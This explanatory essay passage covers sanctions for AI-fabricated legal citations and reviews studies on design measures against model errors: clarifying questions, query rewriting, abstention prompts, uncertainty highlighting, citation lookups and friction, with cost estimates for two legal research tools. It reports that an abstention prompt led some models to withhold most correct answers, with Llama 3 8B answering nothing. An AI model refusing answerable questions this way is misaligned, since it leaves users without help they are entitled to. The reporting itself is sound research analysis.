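The median payment in Vaquill's count of US lawyers was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204, in *Couvrette*. These figures mix fines with repayments of opponents' costs. US federal judges must limit a fine to what is enough to deter the lawyer and others like them, so the figures don't measure the damage. In *Mata*, Castel took the heavy publicity into account when he decided how much more deterrence the lawyers needed.

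A lawyer's behaviour after the error is discovered also affects the size of the fine. Vaquill quotes two federal appeals courts that said more candid lawyers might have received lighter sanctions. In one of these cases, *Lnu v. Blanche*, the lawyers were fined $2,500 each and suspended. Equal fines may therefore follow errors of quite different sizes if one lawyer was frank and the other evasive.

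Fines alone give lawyers little reason to check a brief. Suppose checking takes an hour that the lawyer could otherwise bill at $300. If the fine is $3,000, the check pays for itself only if the lawyer would have at least a 10% chance of being fined without it. For most briefs, the risk is much lower. The case for checking therefore depends on the other consequences of errors, including those for the client and the opponent.

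Opponents don't always recover the cost of finding errors. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes courts that ordered lawyers to pay for the time the other side spent identifying fabricated citations. The Kansas court couldn't order this because it had raised the question of sanctions itself, and the rule excludes such payments in that case. Overstock's lawyers had compiled a table of the errors, and their client presumably paid for it. In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers didn't ask for their costs.

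The effect on clients is harder to establish. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that the judge in the Massachusetts case barred the plaintiffs' lawyer from representing them, which would usually mean paying a new one to learn the case. But the plaintiffs in the Delaware fee dispute won despite the false descriptions in their brief.

A party whose lawyer cites fake cases may also lose for unrelated reasons. In July 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against a former employee of Florida's prison system whose lawyer had cited two nonexistent opinions and at least five nonexistent quotations. Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026) reports that the employee lost because he couldn't link his dismissal to his complaints. The court struck the false material, ordered payment of the employer's fees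 for the sanctions dispute and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. The lawyer never explained where the citations came from, so the use of AI is suspected but not confirmed.

In all of these cases, someone found the errors before they could decide the outcome. The most damaging error would be a made-up precedent that neither the opponent nor the judge noticed, and that made someone lose a case. The database would include such a ruling only if somebody later discovered the mistake, and until then other lawyers could cite it as a real decision.

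## What interface design can change

In most of the court cases, a busy person had to remember to make the check that would have caught the error. A product can run some of those checks automatically. It can also prompt the user for missing facts, instruct the model when to decline, or show the reader which parts of an answer to doubt. Each measure has a drawback, usually extra time or fewer right answers. When a design makes errors rarer, people can also become less careful about the remaining ones.

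### Asking before answering

The simplest remedy for an underspecified request is to stop the user from sending it. A legal research form could require a jurisdiction and a date, so that the model never has to guess them. Having ordinary software reject a form with an empty field is more reliable than depending on the model to detect the missing information. Forms suit tasks where every user has to supply the same few facts. The designers of a general chatbot can't predict which facts will matter, so the chatbot has to ask for them.

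In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how such questions affect the reader. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, with the requirements listed on screen. Half answered two questions about their preferences before seeing the assistant's recommendation, and the other half saw it straight away. Two of every three recommendations broke a stated requirement. For example, the assistant asks whether the user wants to install a smart lock themselves, then recommends a lock that suits self-installation but takes two weeks to arrive, although the user needs it installed within a week.

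| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Recommendations for which people opened a source | 46% | 37% |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The difference in source use could be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. The questions made people more willing to accept recommendations of both kinds, by similar amounts. People accepted 60% of flawed recommendations when the flaw concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned something else. People who had answered a question about installation may have felt that the assistant had dealt with installation. Seeing their own preference in the recommendation may also have reassured them. The experiment can't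 separate these two explanations.

The researchers fixed the number of errors, so they measured only this side effect. In ordinary use, clarifying questions should also make errors rarer. With these acceptance rates, the expected-loss formula implies that questions reduce the loss from errors only when they cut the error rate by more than a quarter (39/52 = 0.75). A question that recovers Geronimo's name would probably cut it by well over a quarter, since the missing detail multiplied the odds of an error by about four, but a question about a minor preference might not cut it enough.

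People could find all the planted errors by comparing the recommendation with the list of requirements. Other errors are harder to spot. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified an error that conflicted with the requirements, but only one identified a factual error that contradicted a source. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a product should run extra checks on the parts of an answer it has asked users about, because users are least likely to question those parts.

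### Rewriting the question

A product can also rewrite a question before the model answers it. QueryBandits, a system that researchers at JPMorgan describe in *No One Size Fits All*, learns which kind of rewrite to use for each question. GPT-4o first checks the question for 17 features, such as ambiguity, rare words and nested clauses. The system then picks one of five ways to rewrite it, and GPT-4o writes the new version and answers it. A program scores the answer against a known correct one. A language model's assessment of correctness counts for 60% of the score, and two measures of matching words count for the rest.

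The name refers to the bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines and learns about a machine only by playing it. QueryBandits likewise sees a score only for the rewrite it chose, so it has to balance trying uncertain rewrites against using ones that have worked. The most successful version uses a method called Thompson sampling. For each rewrite, it estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the score and how uncertain that estimate is. When a question arrives, it draws a random weight for each feature from the range it considers plausible and calculates

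x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ + … + x₁₇θ₁₇,

where each x is 1 if the question has that feature and 0 if not, and each θ is the weight it drew. It uses the rewrite with the highest total and updates the estimates for that rewrite. The ranges are wide at first, so it tries all five rewrites. As they narrow, it increasingly picks the one that has worked best on similar questions.

Across 16 sets of questions, GPT-4o averaged 68.1% accuracy without rewriting and 76.6% with QueryBandits. Applying the same rewrite to every question didn't help. Paraphrasing or simplifying gave 68.2%, and adding detail lowered accuracy to 61.9%. The researchers report that QueryBandits beat no rewriting on 87.5% of questions, but a slightly closer match in wording counts as a win in that figure, even if both answers are right.

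Each rewrite did well with some features and badly with others:

| Rewrite | Best feature | Worst feature |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The question has a checkable answer | It takes something for granted |
| Simplify | It contains conversational cues, such as polite phrases | It uses a superlative |
| Resolve vague references | It has nested clauses | It uses words with several meanings |
| Add names and details | It already specifies a time, place or number | It is ambiguous |
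| Define terms | It uses rare or technical words | It has nested clauses |

The researchers suggest that simplifying a question about the largest or oldest of something can remove the comparison, and that adding detail to an ambiguous question only adds noise because there is nothing definite to build on. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them and describe the patterns as correlations.

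The 8.5-point gain would be much smaller on ordinary questions. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in the original wording and got wrong in one to three of five rewordings, so wording mattered for every question. When they used the benchmarks' original wording and allowed the system to leave a question unchanged, it usually learned to do that. They think GPT-4o had memorized the benchmarks.

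The accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile. An algorithm that ignores the features has no way to distinguish questions, so on average it can't beat the best single rewrite for each set of questions. Those best rewrites average 68.9%, yet EXP3, which ignores the features, scored 75.6%. With roughly 17,000 questions, the gap is too large to be chance, so the figures probably don't come from the same questions under the same conditions. Using the features added about 4 points to Thompson sampling, which scored 72.2% without them, but the full system beat EXP3 by only 1 point.

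A product also has no answer key for its users' questions, so the system would have to learn on test questions beforehand. Rewriting a question can't recover a fact that only the user knows. If the system replaces "this chief" with "Geronimo", it is still guessing, but in the question instead of the answer, and the user can catch that only if the product displays the new wording. The method takes little computing, with a median of about 500 tokens per question including the scoring, though the extra steps add some delay.

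### Permission to say "I don't know"

A developer can tell a model in its standing instructions that it may abstain. To find out how many right answers are lost this way, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, had models give their best guess after each abstention. They compared three prompts on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. The first contained only the question, and the second also told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The third, I-CALM, asked for a confidence score, stated the points for each outcome and listed principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence."

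The table converts their results into outcomes per 100 questions (rounded, so some rows add up to 101):

| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | Permission to abstain | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Permission to abstain | 48 | 23 | 30 |
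| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 48 | 23 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 31 | 66 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Permission to abstain | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 22 | 23 | 55 |

Simple permission affected the three models very differently. It made Llama 3 8B useless but worked almost exactly as well as the longer I-CALM prompt for Gemini. With simple permission, GPT-5 mini withheld 53% of the answers it would have got right, compared with 19% with I-CALM.

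GPT-5 mini's many abstentions under simple permission, which Zong and colleagues treat as a fault, are an advantage in some uses. Compared with simple permission, I-CALM gave roughly one extra wrong answer for each extra right one. Simple permission is therefore better whenever a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, as is often the case in legal research but rarely in a pub quiz.

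I-CALM told the model it would score 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. If p is the probability that an answer is right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, so the model should answer only when it is more than 70% sure. GPT-5 mini's answers were right 64.5% of the time, so it was overconfident, didn't apply the threshold, or both.

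Models respond to announced points, but they don't seem to calculate when answering is worth the risk. In a separate test, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, which means the model should answer only if it is at least 99.4% sure. The share of answers that were wrong hardly changed, going from 41.8% to 42.5%. They also tried a reward of 40 points for abstaining, which makes answering a mistake even for a model that is certain. The model still gave 68% of the right answers it could have given. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) similarly reports that models kept answering as penalties rose, and that telling them to use their stated confidence to decide made almost no difference.

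An instruction to abstain below a stated confidence threshold may work with one model and fail with another. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that an instruction used with GPT-4o hardly affected Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the stated threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. A company that changes its model therefore needs to retest its abstention instruction, on questions the model can answer as well as ones it can't.

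Abstention may be easier when the input shows that evidence is missing. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a 50-item test in which an instruction to abstain eliminated hallucinations in GPT-4o but also led it to decline 10% of the answerable items. The test is too small to give a precise rate.

The standing instructions should also not ask for short answers by default, because that request made most of the models tested in Phare worse at resisting false stories. A product with little screen space could let the model write a normal answer and hide the detail behind a button, but any correction of a false premise would have to stay visible, because it may be what the user most needs.

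### Showing doubt in the answer

An interface can include fields in each answer for the model's assumptions and any requirements it couldn't meet. Instructions alone change a model's behavior unevenly, but software can reject an answer that leaves a required field blank. The model may still fill the field with something false or trivial.

Each entry should be narrow. A tick beside "installation" would suggest that the assistant had checked everything about it, while "suits self-installation; delivery date not checked" shows the reader what still needs checking. Zheng and colleagues warn that marking a whole topic as covered could strengthen the false reassurance they observed.

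Highlighting doubtful words seems an obvious way to direct attention, but one experiment found that it also made people reject good advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 397 US crowd workers answered logic questions from a law school admission test, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. About half the advice was wrong. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer:

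| Form of advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% |
| With doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% |

None of the changes significantly improved people's final accuracy. The reminder gave the best balance between following good advice and rejecting bad advice, and was the only design to improve it significantly. On a second task, estimating the number of objects in a picture, no design significantly improved this balance.

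Highlighting is especially unlikely to improve decisions when the tool is accurate. If the rates in the table held and both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, it would help only when less than about 56% of the advice people disagreed with was good. People also spent longer on highlighted advice and rated it less accurate and less helpful than ordinary advice.

The highlights marked words the model had given a low probability. A word can have a low probability simply because several others would fit equally well, so a highlighted word isn't necessarily part of a false claim. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting places where an explanation contradicts itself, which software can look for. Readers can check a contradiction directly, as with the population figures for Brazil, but the researchers haven't tested such highlights.

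A signal about the whole answer, like the traffic-light ratings in the trial with physicians, may be more useful than marks on individual words.

When a claim rests on a document, the product can link to the exact passage. This saves the reader from searching a 40-page judgment for one sentence. The link doesn't guarantee that the passage supports the claim, so the reader still has to compare them.

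### Checks before the answer is used

A program can check some details without the user's help by looking up each cited case in a legal database, each reference in an index of publications and each software package in its registry. A tool that drafts documents can do this before the user sees the draft and remove whatever it can't find.

A match alone does not show that the model's output is correct. A fabricated reference can carry a working link to an unrelated article, so the program also has to compare the title and authors. An invented package name may produce a match because an attacker has registered it. Searching the text of a decision would expose an invented quotation, like the one attributed to *Liquid Dynamics* in the Kansas patent case, but not a false paraphrase of a real case, like the description of *Perconti* in Delaware.

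Strict matching also raises false alarms. Most of the near misses that Naser rechecked were real references, so a tool that deleted every near miss would lose many real sources. It would be better to show the user the closest record and ask whether it is the right one.

Other designs add friction, an obstacle meant to make people think before they use an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a trial in which 214 people reviewed plans and drafts by GPT-4o for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. After a first look, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second had to consider what would happen if a key step failed, and a third did both. A control group just clicked "Proceed".

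No group accepted significantly fewer flawed drafts than the control group. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer than those who imagined failures, but it is unclear how they compared with the control group. Their raw accuracy was higher than the control group's, but in the paper's adjusted analysis, their odds of being accurate were less than half the control group's. The prompts had no right or wrong answers, so people could complete them without finding anything.

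Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six designs that were more obstructive, with 24 people doing short writing tasks. One made users draft their own response before they saw the model's. Another blurred the model's response unless the user held down four keys at once. All six designs increased workload, the time people took, and their sense that the text was their own. The experiment didn't measure whether users caught more errors.

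Chen and Gero found that extra effort could keep people involved when it went into the content, but got in the way when it went into operating the interface. Having people draft their own view first is therefore more promising than making them hold down keys, but it offers limited protection. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, everyone committed to an answer before seeing any advice, and people who then saw ordinary advice still followed 56% of the bad advice that contradicted their answer.

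Requiring users to check a specific item may work better than a general prompt to reflect, though neither trial tested such a requirement. For example, a drafting tool could block export of a brief until the lawyer had opened the cited passage of each case. At three minutes per case, checking a brief that cites 20 cases would take an hour. A lawyer in a hurry could also open each passage without reading it.

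### Objections to these designs

Users may learn to ignore warnings. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* raises this possibility about its own reminder, which participants saw only four times. If 5% of answers are wrong, a notice under every answer is a false alarm 95% of the time. At the same error rate, a check that flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones would flag about nine answers in every 100. Nearly half of those would be wrong, so readers would have a much better reason to pay attention.

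Sources can reassure people who never open them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources helped even though most participants never opened one. But all those sources were real and relevant, so the result doesn't justify a tool that might invent them. A product should confirm that a source exists before linking to it and show the supporting sentence beside the claim, so readers can compare the two without clicking.

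A model's questions seem to annoy people mainly when the questions are bad. Participants in the study by Zheng and colleagues rated the questions' usefulness at about 8 out of 10, and only 17% agreed that answering them took extra effort. The researchers had screened the questions for relevance and offered two ready-made answers to each. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) reports a test in which 33 people with programming experience worked with coding agents. They rated the number of questions from an agent trained to ask them as "about right" in 79% of cases, and often said that GPT-5 asked too few. They also criticized the trained agent for generic or excessive questions.

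Clarifying questions raised both user satisfaction and the acceptance of flawed recommendations. Their popularity may be the bigger problem, because a company that judged its design by satisfaction scores would keep the questions and miss the extra errors its users accepted.

A more basic objection is that developers, not users, should bear the burden of a model's errors. The evidence partly supports this, since asking people to reflect had no clear benefit, while an abstention instruction or a database lookup requires nothing from them in advance. But the developer can't know which state's law a user needs or how much a mistake would harm that user. A fair division is for the product to prompt the user for those facts and do as much of the checking as it can.

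### Two designs for a legal research tool

The expected-loss formula can show how these effects combine. Suppose a law firm is choosing between two tools. Design A is a chat box that answers every request and adds a general disclaimer. Design B has a form with fields for the jurisdiction, the date and a neutral statement of the issue. It can abstain, and it looks up every cited case before showing an answer.

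All the inputs below are assumptions. With design B, lawyers act on a third more of the errors they see, in line with the rise from 39% to 52% in the experiment on clarifying questions. Each abstention costs $100 in extra research, and the form takes one minute of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour.

| Per 1,000 requests | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | 1,000 | 900 |
| Answers with an invented case, before any check | 20 | 10 |
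| Answers with an invented case, as shown to the lawyer | 20 | 1 |
| Answers that misdescribe a real case | 60 | 40 |
| Chance that the lawyer acts on an error | 15% | 20% |
| Loss per error acted on | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected loss from errors | $60,000 | $41,000 |
| Extra research after abstentions | $0 | $10,000 |
| Time spent on the form | $0 | $5,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | $56,000 |

Lawyers see about half as many errors with Design B, but it saves only 7% overall. Without the lookup, it would cost $65,000 and be the worse choice. It would also be worse if lawyers acted on more than about 22% of its errors instead of 20%. The table leaves out false alarms from the lookup. If each took six minutes to resolve, about 130 of them would cancel the saving.

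With the other assumptions unchanged, design B is cheaper only if an error costs more than about $3,900. For filings where a mistake could cost $50,000, design B would save $175,000 per 1,000 requests. For background reading, the chat box might be good enough.

Of the 41 errors that design B still shows to lawyers, 40 are false descriptions of real cases, so a better lookup would save almost nothing. Suppose the firm instead had the tool print the relevant passage beside each description, and this lowered the chance that a lawyer acts on an error from 20% to 15%. Expected losses would fall by about $10,000. Spending 30 seconds per answer reading the passages would cost $2,250 in lawyers' time. The net saving would be about $8,000, twice what the firm gained by switching from design A to design B.
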